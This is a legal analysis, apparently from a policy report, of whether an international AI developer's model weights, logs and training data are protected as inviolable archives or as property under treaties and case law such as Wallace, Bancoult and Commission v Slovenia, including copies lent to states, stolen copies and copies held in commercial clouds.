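The purpose of the rule supports treating weights as archives. Raab-Gray and Marelli write that archives are inviolable to keep an organization's data confidential, and the weights are what the AI body most needs to keep confidential. It would be odd for the rule to stop State H from reading the canteen's invoices but not from copying the model. The International Criminal Court and the World Bank may need secrecy mainly so that people will speak to them frankly, which has little to do with weights. But the Canadian court gave the purpose as the proper working of the organization, which is broad enough to cover weights.

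The argument that weights are archives should not rest on the purpose of inviolability alone. A prototype chip may be just as secret as the weights, but no reading of "document" would cover it. Purpose can help a court choose between two reasonable meanings of a word. Both meanings are reasonable here, so purpose ought to favour the AI body.

Because the protection of archives usually has no exceptions, a cautious judge might still refuse to extend it to a technology that the drafters could not have imagined, especially if the AI body could rely on its property rights instead. The AI body has the better argument under the General Convention's wording, but the result is not certain.

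### Logs, data and weights, one by one

The table shows whether each kind of material would likely count as archives under wording like the General Convention's and under wording like that of the ICRC's agreement with Luxembourg.

| Material | Agreement protects archives and "all documents" | Agreement names data, software and equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Training logs | Almost certainly archives | Almost certainly |
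| User logs | Very likely | Almost certainly |
| Licensed training data | Very likely | Almost certainly |
| Personal data | Same as the file that contains it | Same as the file that contains it |
| Checkpoints | Probably | Almost certainly |
| Final weights | Probably, with slightly less confidence | Almost certainly |
| Weights in chip memory | Uncertain when the model is in use, unlikely during training | Very likely |

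Training logs are records in the ordinary sense, even though a program writes most of them, just as a computer-generated bank statement is a document. Raab-Gray and Marelli also count metadata, such as information about access to certain files, as data under the Luxembourg agreement.

User logs are slightly less certain to count as archives because users write half of each exchange and may be paying customers, but neither fact should matter much. The UN wording covers documents that the organization merely holds, and Raab-Gray and Marelli report that the prevailing view of archives includes information an organization has collected or received. Commercial use does not remove the protection unless the treaty provides for this. A company could sue INMARSAT over a commercial contract, but could not make it produce its files on the contract.

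The BCCLA's objection is strongest for user logs. Suppose a user on trial in State H for planning an attack says the full conversation would show that they were researching a novel. The court could not compel the AI body to produce the log, but the body should do so voluntarily. Refusing would probably make judges less sympathetic to its other claims.

The UN wording covers licensed training data because the AI body holds it, even though someone else owns it. Books, articles and labelled examples are documents under any reading. If a treaty says only "archives", State H might argue that a million licensed books are a library rather than an archive, but the ruling in *Wallace* is probably broad enough to answer that. The UN wording also doesn't require the AI body to hold a document lawfully. If a licence expired and the AI body kept the data, the publisher might have a good claim under the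 contract, but no court could order a search of the disks to prove it.

Personal data, such as names, addresses and medical details, has the same protection as the training data, user logs or staff records that contain it. This keeps it from State H's police, but also makes it harder for people to enforce their rights over their own data. For example, someone who asked the AI body to delete a home address from its logs could not have the national regulator inspect the logs to check that the address was gone.

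The regulator may have no authority over the organization. LALIVE's *The revised Swiss data protection act and international organisations* (2024), a law firm's note, explains that the Swiss act excludes processing by institutions that have immunity from jurisdiction under Switzerland's host state law. UN agencies were never subject to the act. Luxembourg's agreement with the ICRC acknowledges that the ICRC processes personal data under its own rules. An AI developer with many thousands of users would need such rules more than most organizations, and would need someone independent of its management to enforce them.

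Checkpoints have a slightly better claim to being archives than the final weights do, because a copy that preserves the model at a particular moment looks like a record. But the final weights are often the same as the last checkpoint. If State H accepted that checkpoints were documents but denied that the final weights were, it would have to argue that the last checkpoint stopped being a document when the AI body began to use it. It would be more consistent to argue that neither is a document.

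Weights in chip memory are the hardest case. During training they change at every step, so there is no fixed version to call a document until the next checkpoint is saved. When the model is answering users, the weights may stay in memory unchanged for weeks, but they are lost if the power fails. *Wallace* refers to "stored documents", and State H could argue that weights held in such memory are not stored.

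The AI body's best answer is that the chips hold an open copy of a stored file. A letter remains part of the archives when a clerk moves it from the cabinet to a desk, and police who photographed it there would be reading the archives. This argument works for a model in use, but perhaps not for one in training. The AI body could also argue that the chips' memory is a data storage medium under the Swiss formula. The uncertainty matters less in State H than it would in a rented hall elsewhere, because police in State H would normally have to enter inviolable premises to reach the chips.

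Negotiators could avoid most of these arguments by naming weights, checkpoints and logs in the definition of archives, and by covering copies in memory as well as on disk. The list should begin with "includes", like INMARSAT's, so that it does not exclude future kinds of file. The same words should appear in the convention that all the members join. If only the headquarters agreement with State H named weights, State M could argue that the convention's drafters had left them out on purpose.

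## Weights as property and assets

If a court decided that weights are not documents, the AI body could still defend them as its property. Section 3 of the UN's 1946 General Convention makes UN property and assets immune from "search, requisition, confiscation, expropriation and any other form of interference". It protects them "wherever located and by whomsoever held", against legislation and court orders as well as police action. The convention on the UN's specialized agencies (United Nations, 1949) contains the same clause.

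The servers, disks and chips that the AI body owns are plainly property, so State H could not seize them. It is less clear whether the files on them are property too. This matters most when the AI body keeps weights on someone else's machines, as in State P.

### What the clause prohibits

The UN reads "search" broadly, according to the International Law Commission's *The Practice of the United Nations, the Specialized Agencies* (1967), a study by UN staff. If a UN lorry is carrying sacks of food, border officials should accept the UN's statement of the contents, and opening a sack to check would be a search. By analogy, State H could not open one of the AI body's disks to see whether it held weights or canteen accounts, which is a lot to ask of a government worried about a dangerous model.

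The words "any other form of interference" cover more than taking property. The study suggests that unusually burdensome customs paperwork might count. In 1952, when a state refused to let a UN plane take off, the UN told it that the refusal was inconsistent with section 3, even though the state had not taken the plane. On this reading, State H would also breach the clause if it ordered the AI body to delete its weights or used a software update to disable the body's chips.

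The reference to legislation would help the AI body if State H passed a law requiring every AI developer to deposit a copy of its weights with a regulator. It might also help against export controls. In 1950 UN lawyers considered a rule requiring buyers to pay for exported goods in dollars. They read section 3 together with section 7, which exempts the UN from export restrictions on "articles" for its official use, and concluded that such a rule could not completely block UN purchases. The AI body could make the same argument if State H banned it from sending a backup to State P, though H might reply that a file sent over a network is not an article.

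These are the UN's own readings of its own privileges, and governments need not share them.

### From bank accounts to data

Buchan and Tsagourias argue in their Lieber Institute article that data can be property under section 3. An organization's property and assets include things with no physical form, such as its bank accounts. They reason that if section 3 protects those, it can also protect data and computer systems, and a state that hacks them may be committing a prohibited search or interference.

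The bank account shows that the clause is not limited to physical objects, but it is a weak analogy for weights. According to *Law Commission final report on digital assets*, a note by the law firm A&O Shearman, English law traditionally recognizes two kinds of personal property: things that a person can possess, such as a bag of gold, and legal claims, such as a debt. A bank account is a claim against the bank. Weights are not a claim against anyone, so a lawyer could accept that the UN owns its bank accounts and still deny that it can own a list of numbers.

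The UN takes a broader position. Its chief lawyer wrote in *Impact of European Union Data Protection Law* (2024), a letter to the European Data Protection Board, that all data processed by or for UN organizations are part of their archives and documents, and fall under their "property and assets". This would include data that a contractor processes on its own machines. The letter cites several treaties but no court ruling. It was also part of a dispute in which the UN objected to European companies and public bodies that wanted it to accept EU privacy rules before they sent it data.

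The Board's chair replied three months later but did not address the claim about property. Talus (2024) wrote that those who send personal data to international organizations must comply with EU law, and pointed to existing guidance that covers privileges and immunities.

China Kennisnetwerk's *The Legal Protection of International Organisations' Data* (2023) agrees with the UN that its digital data are property and assets, whatever server or cloud service holds them. On this view, China's data protection law should not apply to UN data in the UN's regional data centre there. But the report's only authorities for treating data as property are an earlier letter from the same UN lawyer and a report by UN inspectors, so it adds little independent support.

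The structure of the General Convention may provide a better argument than any of these. Its rule on archives is in an article headed "Property, funds and assets", next to the rules on premises and bank accounts. The drafters seem to have regarded an organization's records as one of the things it owns. A record is valuable mainly for the information it contains, so it would be odd if "assets" covered only the paper.

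### Legal systems in which nobody can own data

State H could object that nobody can own data under its law, so the AI body has no property for the treaty to protect. English law comes close to this position, since it does not accept property rights in pure information. In *New recommendations for reform and development of the law on digital assets*, the Law Commission, the official law reform body for England and Wales, recommended legislation to confirm a third category of personal property. Parliament passed such a law in 2025 but left the courts to decide what belongs in the category.

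Weights would probably not qualify as property under the Law Commission's approach, which considers whether a thing is "rivalrous". The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that a thing is rivalrous if one person's use of it necessarily interferes with someone else's equivalent use at the same time. A crypto-token is rivalrous because two people cannot both spend it, but weights are not, since ten data centres can run the same model at once. The Commission thought digital files and records were unlikely to qualify as property. Mishcon de Reya, another law firm, calls rivalrousness a particularly useful way to separate digital assets from ordinary files.

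The AI body would first answer that the treaty's terms have a meaning independent of national law. If national law determined what counts as property, State M might have to protect a file that State H could seize, even though both had accepted the same obligation. A state could also reduce its obligations by changing its property law. State H might reply that the AI body acquires things under national law, for example when it buys servers from a local company. But national law can determine who owns a particular server without determining what kinds of things the treaty protects.

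The AI body should also rely on the word "assets", which is wider than "property". Businesses routinely treat software and know-how as assets, and a set of weights that cost billions of dollars to produce is an asset in any ordinary sense. The law usually gives the holder of the weights some rights as well. A report from INTA, an association of trademark owners, found that every jurisdiction it surveyed protects data in some form, though the rules vary widely. If State H's law lets the AI body sue a former engineer for selling the weights, H would find it awkward to argue that they do not belong to the AI body.

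These answers would probably persuade an international tribunal, but a national judge trained in English law might be harder to convince. That is a good reason for the AI body to own the disks that store its weights, because a disk is indisputably property and police usually have to search it to get the files.

### Copying without taking

Another objection is that requisition, confiscation and expropriation all involve taking something from its owner. Copying the weights leaves the AI body's files in place, so it fits none of these terms well.

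Copying fits "search" much better. Police who copy files from a disk normally look at what is on it first, and the UN treats any check of contents as a search. But an officer might clone the whole disk without opening any files, and then claim not to have searched it. The AI body would then have to rely on the words "any other form of interference".

State H might argue that these words cover only acts similar to those listed before them, and that the listed acts are forms of taking. This argument fails because the list includes searches, which take nothing from the owner either. An official could open a sack of food, look inside and close it again, and the UN would still regard this as a breach.

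The UN has used the word "confiscation" even where the owner kept the property. According to the International Law Commission study, the UN protested in 1959 to a government that had cut the value of certain large banknotes to a tenth. The UN and its agencies held some of these notes, which the government had given them to pay for local aid work. The UN called the devaluation a confiscation because it destroyed most of the notes' value.

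Copying can do similar damage to weights. If State H copied the model and gave it to a national company, customers could buy the same service elsewhere, and the AI body's files would be worth much less. If H kept its copy secret and used it only for intelligence work, the loss would be harder to show. The AI body would do better to call secret copying interference rather than confiscation, because interference does not depend on lost value.

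Copying is very likely a breach under the full wording of section 3, but probably not under a text that bans only confiscation.

### Weights built with other people's data or money

Section 3 protects the UN's own property, wherever it is. Buchan and Tsagourias add that the property must presumably be identifiable as the organization's. An AI developer could have trouble showing that its model weights meet either requirement.

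The training data is the clearest example. If a publisher licenses its books to the AI body, the publisher still owns the copyright, and the AI body has only a right to use them. That right may be an asset, but State H could argue the books themselves are not. The archives rule gives stronger protection here because it covers documents that the organization holds but does not own.

A publisher whose books were used in training may have a claim for money, but it does not usually become a part-owner of the weights. Ownership is less certain if the AI body starts from a company's existing model and trains it further, or if a company contributes engineers and chips in return for a share. State H could then say it was acting only against the company's share, but nobody can separate that share from the rest of the file, so any measure against it would also interfere with the AI body's property.

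Some treaties reduce the problem by defining protected property more broadly. The United Nations convention on specialized agencies extends "property and assets" to include property and funds that an agency administers for its official functions. The European Molecular Biology Laboratory's agreement with Italy protects the laboratory's property, assets and files "by whoever owned". This wording is odd because, read literally, it describes property of the laboratory that belongs to someone else. It probably refers to things the laboratory uses, such as the buildings and materials that Italy has lent it, which remain Italian property under the same agreement.

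The AI body should ask for similar wording and should settle ownership in its contracts before training starts. The simplest rule would be that the AI body alone owns the weights and partners receive money or a licence. It should also label its files and storage accounts as its own, so that an official in State P cannot claim to have mistaken them for a company's.

### Narrower protection in American, EU and Italian texts

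The U.S. Code's *Privileges, exemptions, and immunities of international organizations* (1945) is much shorter than section 3. It makes property and assets immune from search, "unless such immunity be expressly waived", and from confiscation, but does not mention requisition, expropriation or other interference. If the AI body kept a backup in the United States and had only this statute to rely on, it could object to a police search of its disks. It would struggle to resist a law requiring a copy of the weights, or a wartime requisition with fair payment.

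Because of the exception for waiver, the AI body would need to be careful with contracts. If it rented space in an American data centre under standard terms allowing government inspections of customers' equipment, a prosecutor could argue that it had expressly waived its immunity from search. The next sentence of the statute makes archives inviolable and does not mention waiver, so the AI body would want weights to count as archives in the United States more than almost anywhere else.

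A separate clause gives organizations and their property the same immunity from lawsuits and judicial process as foreign governments. The Supreme Court held in 2019 that this means the immunity governments have today, which generally does not cover their commercial activities. An organization that develops AI and sells access to its model is therefore more likely to lose this immunity than one that only holds meetings.

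Lawyers also disagree about whether such rules bind states that have not agreed to them. According to a letter in the World Bank's archives about the Organization of American States, the American clause on search and confiscation reflects a customary rule for property used for official purposes. Raab-Gray and Marelli leave open whether the inviolability of property and assets is customary law.

The EU's protocol on privileges protects the EU's property and assets from any "administrative or legal measure of constraint" unless the EU's Court of Justice authorizes it. If the AI body were an EU Joint Undertaking, a national prosecutor would therefore need the Court's permission to seize its servers. In cases about debts, the Court has asked whether the measure would interfere with the EU's functioning and independence. Seizing the weights of a model in use would clearly interfere, but copying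 one user's logs might not. The AI body could no longer refuse a request itself, but State H would not get to rule on its own request, which may be a fair exchange.

Unlike its ban on confiscation, the Italian agreement's ban on "administrative or judicial constraint" covers only what the laboratory uses directly for its goals. The working copy of the AI body's weights would meet that condition, but a government might argue that an idle backup or a retired model was not in direct use. The retired model could still be dangerous if the wrong people obtained it, so the condition removes protection from some files that need it.

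The agreement also lists cases in which the laboratory can waive its immunity from execution, including the enforcement of an arbitration award. Under the General Convention, a waiver can never extend to execution. If the AI body signed a waiver like the laboratory's to reassure a chip supplier and then lost an arbitration to the supplier, the supplier might ask a court for the weights, which could be worth more than everything else the AI body owns.

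### The archives and property rules compared

The AI body's lawyers can and should plead both the rule on archives and the rule on property. The rule on archives is stronger against copying, because the UN has long read it as protecting the information in its files as well as the files themselves. An American appeals court took a similar view in 1954, when it reversed the conviction of a former UN employee who had refused to answer a Senate subcommittee's question. The court held that she could not legally reveal information drawn from UN files. The rule on property covers chips and other equipment that are clearly not documents.

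The table uses the General Convention's wording, with the AI body in place of the UN.

| Point | Archives (section 4) | Property and assets (section 3) |
|---|---|---|
| What is covered | Archives and all documents the body owns or holds; weights probably count | Equipment certainly; weights if data can be an asset, which is likely but disputed |
| Does location matter? | No | No |
| Does the holder matter? | Not if the document belongs to the body; otherwise the body must hold it | No, as long as the property is the body's |
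| Is copying caught? | Yes, if weights count as documents | Very likely, as a search or other interference |
| Is waiver possible? | The text provides for none, and Canada's Supreme Court allowed none under the World Bank's similar rule | Section 3 provides for none; section 2 allows express waiver of immunity from legal process, but never from execution |

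## Copies held by member states, companies and others

State M has a copy of the weights on its own computers. The rules on archives and property apply wherever a file is, but the AI body must show that the copy still belongs to it. This may be difficult, because courts generally hold that a document stops being part of an organization's archives when the organization gives it to an outsider.

The Supreme Court of Canada stated in *Wallace* that when the World Bank sends an outside party a copy of a document, that copy is no longer part of the Bank's archives, although the original still is. The loss of protection is modest for a letter, because the Bank chose to reveal that letter and keeps the rest of the file private, but it is much greater for model weights, because the copy is as useful as the original.

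The accused in *Wallace* wanted documents that the Bank still held, so the Canadian judges did not need to decide how far inviolability protects copies held by others. British courts have considered harder cases, where someone leaks a document or shares it with restrictions on its use.

### The Tin Council's papers

The International Tin Council was a treaty organization in London that tried to stabilize the price of tin. It collapsed in 1985, owing about £900 million to banks and metal brokers. In one of the lawsuits that followed, *Shearson Lehman Brothers Inc v Maclaine Watson and Co Ltd*, private firms wanted to use the Council's papers as evidence. The Council joined the case to stop them, relying on a British order that gave its archives the same inviolability as an embassy's.

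The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled in December 1987. The judges worked from agreed assumptions about how the papers had got out, one of them being that a member of the Council's staff had given a document to an outsider without authority. Kentridge, the defendants' barrister, argued that inviolability only restrains the host state, so even a thief could use a stolen document in court. Lord Bridge rejected this, saying that the purpose of inviolability was to protect privacy and that a court would defeat that purpose if it let the thief, or anyone who got the document from the thief, rely on it.

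The Council's victory was limited, because the Lords protected a leaked document only if the recipient knew that nobody had authorized its release. In a later case, Lord Sumption described the test slightly differently, saying that a document loses protection if the organization authorized its release or if the recipient could reasonably assume that it had.

The AI body could therefore lose protection for a copy it never agreed to release. Suppose a senior engineer sells the weights to a company and falsely says that the director has approved the sale. If the company reasonably believes the engineer, a British court might treat the company's copy as an ordinary document. The AI body should let very few people release weights and publish their names, so that a buyer could not reasonably believe anyone else.

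### A leaked embassy cable

The British courts returned to the subject in *R (on the application of Bancoult No 3) v Secretary of State*, which the UK Supreme Court decided in 2018. Britain had removed the inhabitants of the Chagos Islands, in the Indian Ocean, between 1971 and 1973. In 2010 it created a marine reserve around the islands and announced a ban on commercial fishing in it. The chair of the Chagos Refugees Group went to court, arguing that the real purpose was to stop the islanders from returning.

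His main evidence was a May 2009 cable in which the US embassy in London reported on a meeting with British officials. According to the cable, one official said a marine park would "in effect, put paid to resettlement claims". WikiLeaks obtained the cable, and two British newspapers published it. UK Human Rights Blog's *Chagossians* (2014) reports that the cable appears to have come from an American facility in Iraq.

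During the trial, the British government objected that the cable belonged to the embassy's inviolable archives. The trial court agreed and refused to treat it as genuine. The Court of Appeal disagreed. It adopted the lawyer F. A. Mann's view that inviolability "simply means freedom from official interferences", which would allow anyone to use a stolen document in court if the host state had no control over its removal. The Supreme Court rejected this view as inconsistent with the Tin Council ruling and with most commentators. All seven judges nevertheless held that the trial court should have admitted the cable, although a majority thought this would not have changed the result.

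One reason was that the leaked copy was probably not the embassy's. Lord Mance wrote that once the cable reached the State Department in Washington, the copy there belonged to the department's files, and nobody could show that the leak came from the embassy. The embassy also did not appear to have restricted how recipients could use the cable. This approach is strict because it treats an embassy and its own foreign ministry as separate holders.

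Lord Sumption reached the same result by applying a test of control. In his view, an electronic file belongs to an embassy's archives if the embassy's staff control access to it, either directly or through the terms on which they sent it to another government body. He did not decide which terms would be enough. Lady Hale agreed only on the understanding that control includes restrictions such as confidentiality markings, which recipients in government must respect. This cable was marked only "Confidential", and she thought it had passed through so many hands that the embassy had lost control of it before WikiLeaks published it.

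The other reason was publication. Lord Sumption wrote that once a document is freely available, the court has no confidentiality left to protect.

The remarks about terms are useful to an organization that lends its files, but a later court could decline to follow them. They were not necessary to the decision, because nobody suggested that the embassy had sent the cable on any terms. The AI body could also argue, under the General Convention's wording on documents "belonging to" the UN, that a copy it owns stays protected even after it loses control of the copy. This argument is open to an organization because it can own documents. Lord Sumption needed a test other than ownership to identify an embassy's papers, because an embassy is not a legal person and its papers belong to its state.

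### Police at the Slovenian central bank

The strongest support for protecting copies in other hands comes from the Court of Justice of the European Union's *European Commission v Republic of Slovenia* (2020). Slovenian police were investigating staff of the country's central bank, including the governor, for suspected abuse of office during the restructuring of another bank in 2013. On 6 July 2016, with orders from a court in Ljubljana, they searched the central bank. They took:

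- all messages sent through the governor's email account
- everything on his office computer and laptop from 2012 to 2014, whatever its content
- papers from those years in his office
- files relating to him from the same period on the bank's server.

The central bank protested that some of this material belonged to the archives of the European Central Bank (ECB) and that the police needed the ECB's consent, but the police continued without involving the ECB. According to Statewatch's *CJEU clarifies the inviolability of EU and European Central Bank archives* (2021), the ECB had faced a similar seizure in Cyprus in 2013, which ended in an amicable settlement. This time the ECB sued in the Slovenian courts and lost, and the European Commission then took Slovenia to the Court of Justice.

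The EU's protocol on privileges does not define archives, so the Court borrowed a definition from a 1983 regulation on opening the EU's historical files to the public. The regulation defines archives as documents of any date, type and medium that EU institutions or their staff have produced or received in the course of their duties, and that relate to the institutions' work.

The Court then held that archives do not have to be on the institution's premises. The protocol already has a separate article on premises, so the article on archives would be redundant if it covered only archives kept there.

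It was harder to show that documents held by Slovenia's central bank could be part of the ECB's archives. The Court reasoned that the ECB and the national central banks form one system. The governors of the euro countries' central banks sit on the ECB's Governing Council, and the national banks carry out the system's tasks under the ECB's instructions. This work requires the banks to exchange documents constantly. The Court concluded that documents connected with those tasks are ECB archives even when a national central bank holds them.

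The Commission could not identify any protected document among those seized, because the Slovenian authorities still had the files. The Court inferred from the quantity of material and the governor's duties that some of it must have been protected, and found a breach on that basis. It also found that Slovenia committed a second breach by failing to cooperate afterwards.

### Slovenia's objections

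Slovenia argued that under international law a document stops being part of the archives once its owner sends it to a third party. The Court answered that "archives of the Union" has its own meaning in EU law, and that national central banks are not third parties in relation to the ECB.

Slovenia also warned that this logic would have absurd results, since national ministers take part in the EU's decisions and EU archives might therefore be on every minister's computer. The Court replied only that its ruling rested on the particularly close relations between the ECB and the national central banks. This keeps the ruling narrow but gives little help in deciding how close another relationship would have to be.

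Another objection was that the ECB should have to prove that the seizure had harmed it, because the EU has immunities only to protect its work. The Court required no such proof, since the protocol makes the archives inviolable without that condition. For the same reason, it did not matter that the police did not intend to interfere with the ECB.

Slovenia's best argument was that if police had to ask the ECB before searching the office of a governor with close links to it, the investigation would not be fully independent and the suspects might go unpunished. The Court accepted that a duty to ask could sometimes hamper an investigation. But the Slovenian authorities had already asked the central bank for information several times, so they did not seem to need the element of surprise. They could also seize documents unrelated to the ECB, ask the ECB to waive its protection and, if it refused,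 ask the EU's courts to order access.

The last option makes the ruling easier to defend, because the ECB does not have the final word. The AI body's members would have to create a similar court or tribunal to have the same safeguard. Without one, State M could fairly object that the AI body would be judge in its own case.

Finally, Slovenia argued that the police had to take everything because the ECB had not labelled its archives or kept them separate. The Court held that the protection does not depend on labels. A similar rule would help the AI body if M's officials stored the borrowed weights on the same server as their own files.

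The Court was interpreting a concept of EU law, so courts elsewhere do not have to follow its ruling. The Court also called the system of central banks a "novel legal construct", so even an EU body could not assume that every partner holding its files would be treated as part of it. The ruling would apply most directly if the AI body were an EU Joint Undertaking, the form that Petropoulos and colleagues prefer. An ordinary treaty organization could rely on it only by analogy.

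### Control, authority and close ties

Under these cases, it matters whether someone with authority released the copy, whether the AI body still controls access to it, and whether the holder is an outsider or part of the AI body's own system. The table applies these three factors to five copies of the weights, assuming that weights count as archives.

| Copy | Released with authority? | Who controls access? | Is the copy still part of the archives? |
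|---|---|---|---|
| Lent to State M | Yes | M, within the terms of the loan, unless the AI body keeps the keys | Uncertain |
| Run by a licensed company | Yes | The company | Very unlikely |
| Given to an outside safety tester | Yes | The tester, for a limited time | Probably not |
| Stolen and posted online | No | Nobody | Yes before publication, probably not afterwards |
| Fine-tuned from the original | Depends on the copy used | Usually whoever fine-tuned it | Depends on who made it and why |

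### The copy lent to State M

M would argue that the AI body is a legal person separate from its members, so a member is an outsider. This issue came up in the Tin Council case. The law report, *Shearson Lehman Brothers Inc. and Another v. Maclaine Watson & Co. Ltd* (2021), lists among the issues whether a document that the Council sent to a member ceased to be the Council's property. *Bancoult* strengthens M's argument, because if an embassy's own foreign ministry holds a separate copy, a member state probably does too.

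The AI body would answer that it lent the copy subject to conditions. If the loan agreement limits who may use the weights, forbids further copying and requires deletion at the end of the loan, Lady Hale's reasoning supports the AI body's argument, and Lord Sumption's does not rule it out. The argument would be stronger if the AI body encrypted the file and kept the key, so that M could start the model only with the AI body's approval. The AI body's staff would then control access directly rather than relying on M's promises.

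The Slovenian ruling might also help, depending on what M does with the model. A national institute that tests or trains the model under the AI body's instructions resembles a national central bank, but a ministry that uses it to answer taxpayers' letters does not, because it is doing M's own work. The founding treaty could settle this by listing the national institutes that belong to the AI body's system and giving the AI body power to instruct them.

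If M's copy is still part of the archives, M's police may not seize it from M's own institute without the AI body's consent. Similarly, in the Slovenian case, one part of the state took files from another. M's government would also have trouble justifying keeping the copy after the loan ended, because that would be unilateral interference with the AI body's document. If the copy is no longer part of the archives, the AI body would have to rely on the loan agreement and the rule on property, which under the General Convention applies whoever holds the property.

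M is a state, so the loan agreement can be a treaty. It should provide that the copy remains part of the AI body's archives and property while M has it. That would be a stronger basis for protection than any of these analogies.

### Licensed companies and safety testers

Petropoulos and colleagues propose licensing models in the middle range of risk to firms, but the firms' copies would have little protection. The AI body would have released them deliberately, and the firms would run them on their own machines for their own customers. A strict licence would make little difference, because Lord Sumption's remark about terms concerned documents sent to "another governmental entity". This reasoning does not cover a business that stores weights only on the AI body's behalf.

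Police in the company's state could therefore get a warrant for the weights, and a court could order the company to produce them in a lawsuit. If the company went bankrupt, its creditors might want to sell them. The licence should require the company to tell the AI body about any such demand, oppose it where the law allows, and ask the court to keep the file secret. These duties would not bind the police, so the AI body should license only models whose weights it could tolerate a government obtaining.

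An outside safety tester has a better claim to count as an insider, because testing the model is part of the AI body's own work. The EU definition includes documents that an institution's "representatives or servants" receive in the performance of their duties, and a tester under contract might qualify as a representative. The claim is weaker under the Canadian rule, because a testing firm with its own offices and computers looks like an outside party regardless of the terms of its contract.

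The AI body can avoid the problem by not handing over a copy. The tester could work in the data hall, or send questions over a network to a model running there. If the tester needs the file itself, the AI body could appoint the tester's experts as temporary staff. Rosalyn Higgins, whom the UK Supreme Court quoted with approval, wrote that a document stays inviolable when a staff member takes it away to work on overnight, or leaves it on a train.

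If the tester were a government institute in State H, H would already have the weights, and the AI body would depend on the terms of the loan, as it does with M.

### Stolen copies

Suppose an engineer copies the weights to a drive and gives it to State H's police as proof that the model is dangerous. The police know that nobody authorized this. Under the British reasoning, H's courts could not admit the copy as evidence. Eileen Denza, a leading writer on diplomatic law, goes further and says that if stolen archives reach the host state, it must return them immediately and may not use them for any purpose.

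This rule protects the weights well but disadvantages a whistleblower who is right. There may be an exception for national security. In the 1940s a Canadian court upheld the conviction of a man named Rose for passing secrets to the Soviet Union. The conviction was based on documents that a defector had taken from the Soviet embassy, and the court relied partly on a state's right to preserve itself. Lord Mance called the ruling controversial, but he left open an exception for similarly extraordinary circumstances. State H would almost certainly argue that a dangerous model met that standard.

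If someone then posted the full weights online, *Bancoult* suggests that the leaked copy would lose its protection. The AI body could argue that the weights were less accessible than a leaked cable, because running a model the size of Kimi K3 takes dozens of expensive chips. Lord Sumption did not count a document as public if it would take others significant effort to discover its contents. But he probably meant the effort of finding a document, and anyone could download the weights, so a court would probably treat their secrecy as lost.

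The AI body has a better argument about harm, because publication did most of its damage to the embassy at once, while each further copy of the weights lets another person misuse the model. This is a good reason to criminalize sharing them, but it does not restore the confidentiality that the judges thought inviolability was meant to protect. State H could download and study the leaked file, but it still could not enter the data hall or seize the original.

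Lord Sumption left open whether a thief who publishes a document may benefit from the publication. If State N had stolen the weights and posted them, the AI body could argue that N should not be allowed to rely on its own leak.

### Fine-tuned models

Developers often fine-tune a finished model by training it a little further on new data for a particular task. The new file usually has the same structure as the original but slightly different numbers, so it is not an exact copy. A company that turned a licensed model into a medical assistant would say it had made a new document of its own. Lord Sumption's control test supports the company, because under that test a document's origin and content do not decide whose archives it belongs to.

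The result could be different for M's national institute. In the Slovenian case, the Court protected documents that the national central banks had issued and exchanged for the system's work. If the AI body instructed the institute to fine-tune the model, the new version could belong to the AI body's archives even though M's staff made it.

Fine-tuning stolen weights should not remove their protection. Lord Sumption extended the protection of stolen documents to their contents, and a lightly retrained model keeps nearly all the abilities of the original. Similarly, a stolen letter retyped with a few words changed would still be the same letter in the ways that mattered to its owner. The argument weakens as the thief trains the model further, and no ruling suggests how much training would end the protection.

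Some fine-tuning leaves the original weights unchanged and stores the adjustments in a small separate file. M could then own that file while the AI body still owned the borrowed weights. When the adjustments are merged into the weights, nobody can separate the two, so the loan agreement should specify who owns fine-tuned versions and require M to delete them with the original. Otherwise M could return the borrowed weights and keep an equally good model.

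## Storage with commercial cloud providers

The AI body keeps its backup in a commercial cloud in State P. It pays a company to store the files and accesses them over a network. The company owns the building, the servers and the disks, and it has no immunity of its own against a court order.

Many international organizations accept this risk. Flores Callejas and Dumitriu (2019) reviewed cloud use for the UN's Joint Inspection Unit in *Managing cloud computing services in the United Nations system*. They found that almost all UN organizations used cloud services and that the biggest providers held most of the UN system's data. A new AI developer might go further and rent the chips that run its model, since building a data hall takes years.

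An AI body that stores its weights with a commercial cloud provider can rely on inviolability to keep them from a government only if three conditions are met. The weights must remain inviolable on the provider's servers, the state seeking them must be legally bound to respect that inviolability, and someone must assert it before the provider hands over the files.

### Machines, keys and backups

When the AI body uploads its 5.6 terabytes, the provider splits the data into pieces and writes each piece to several disks, so that no data is lost if one disk fails. The customer usually chooses a region, which is a group of data centres in one area, and can pay for another copy in a second region. If an engineer selects that option without legal advice, a copy of the weights may be stored in a state that has made no commitments to the AI body. Providers also use subcontractors. Raab-Gray warns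 in *Cloud and Government Access*, a chapter of the Red Cross's data protection handbook, that subcontractors frequently have access to customers' files or to records about them.

Providers normally encrypt stored files, so a thief who steals a disk cannot read them. Whether the provider can read the files depends on who holds the key. In the simplest arrangement, the provider creates and keeps the key, so it can decrypt the weights for a prosecutor. Many providers also let customers manage a key through the provider's key service, but the provider's machines still handle the key whenever they open the file. If the AI body encrypts the weights before uploading them and keeps the key at its seat, the provider cannot read the 5.6 terabytes it stores.

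Encrypting the weights before upload protects a stored backup, but not a model in use. Ordinary chips cannot calculate with encrypted weights, so the server decrypts them before loading them into the chips' memory, where anyone with full control of the machines could in principle copy them. Homomorphic encryption allows calculation on numbers that stay encrypted, but it is far too slow for a model of this size.

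### Custodian or outsider

The General Convention protects the UN's property "wherever located and by whomsoever held", which seems to cover a rented disk. Buchan and Tsagourias conclude in their Lieber Institute article that an organization's data stay protected in the cloud, even on private machines in another state, and when the organization sends them to a private company for analysis. They add, however, that documents lose the protection of archives if the organization gives up control of them.

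State P's prosecutor would rely on that caveat. Courts have held that a copy an organization gives to an outsider is no longer part of its archives. The prosecutor would argue that the cloud company is such an outsider, because the AI body deliberately sent it a copy and the company can move it, delete it or close the account.

The AI body should answer that the provider is a custodian. A copy loses protection when the organization shares its contents with someone who is allowed to use them, and a storage company is not allowed to use them. If the AI body rented a warehouse for boxes of paper files, nobody would think it had disclosed the files to the warehouse owner. The owner could burn the boxes or lock the AI body out, but that control has little to do with who is allowed to read the files.

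Some official opinion supports this. Citing a study by Microsoft and the Estonian government, Raab-Gray reports the US State Department's position that documents may stay protected when held by a third party acting as a state's agent or contractor. She also cites guidelines from the EU's data protection supervisor for the view that an organization's privileges and immunities continue to apply in a cloud. The UN's inspectors thought that immunity should cover any information that UN bodies own, wherever a third party stores it. None of these is a court ruling, and the State Department's position concerns the documents of states.

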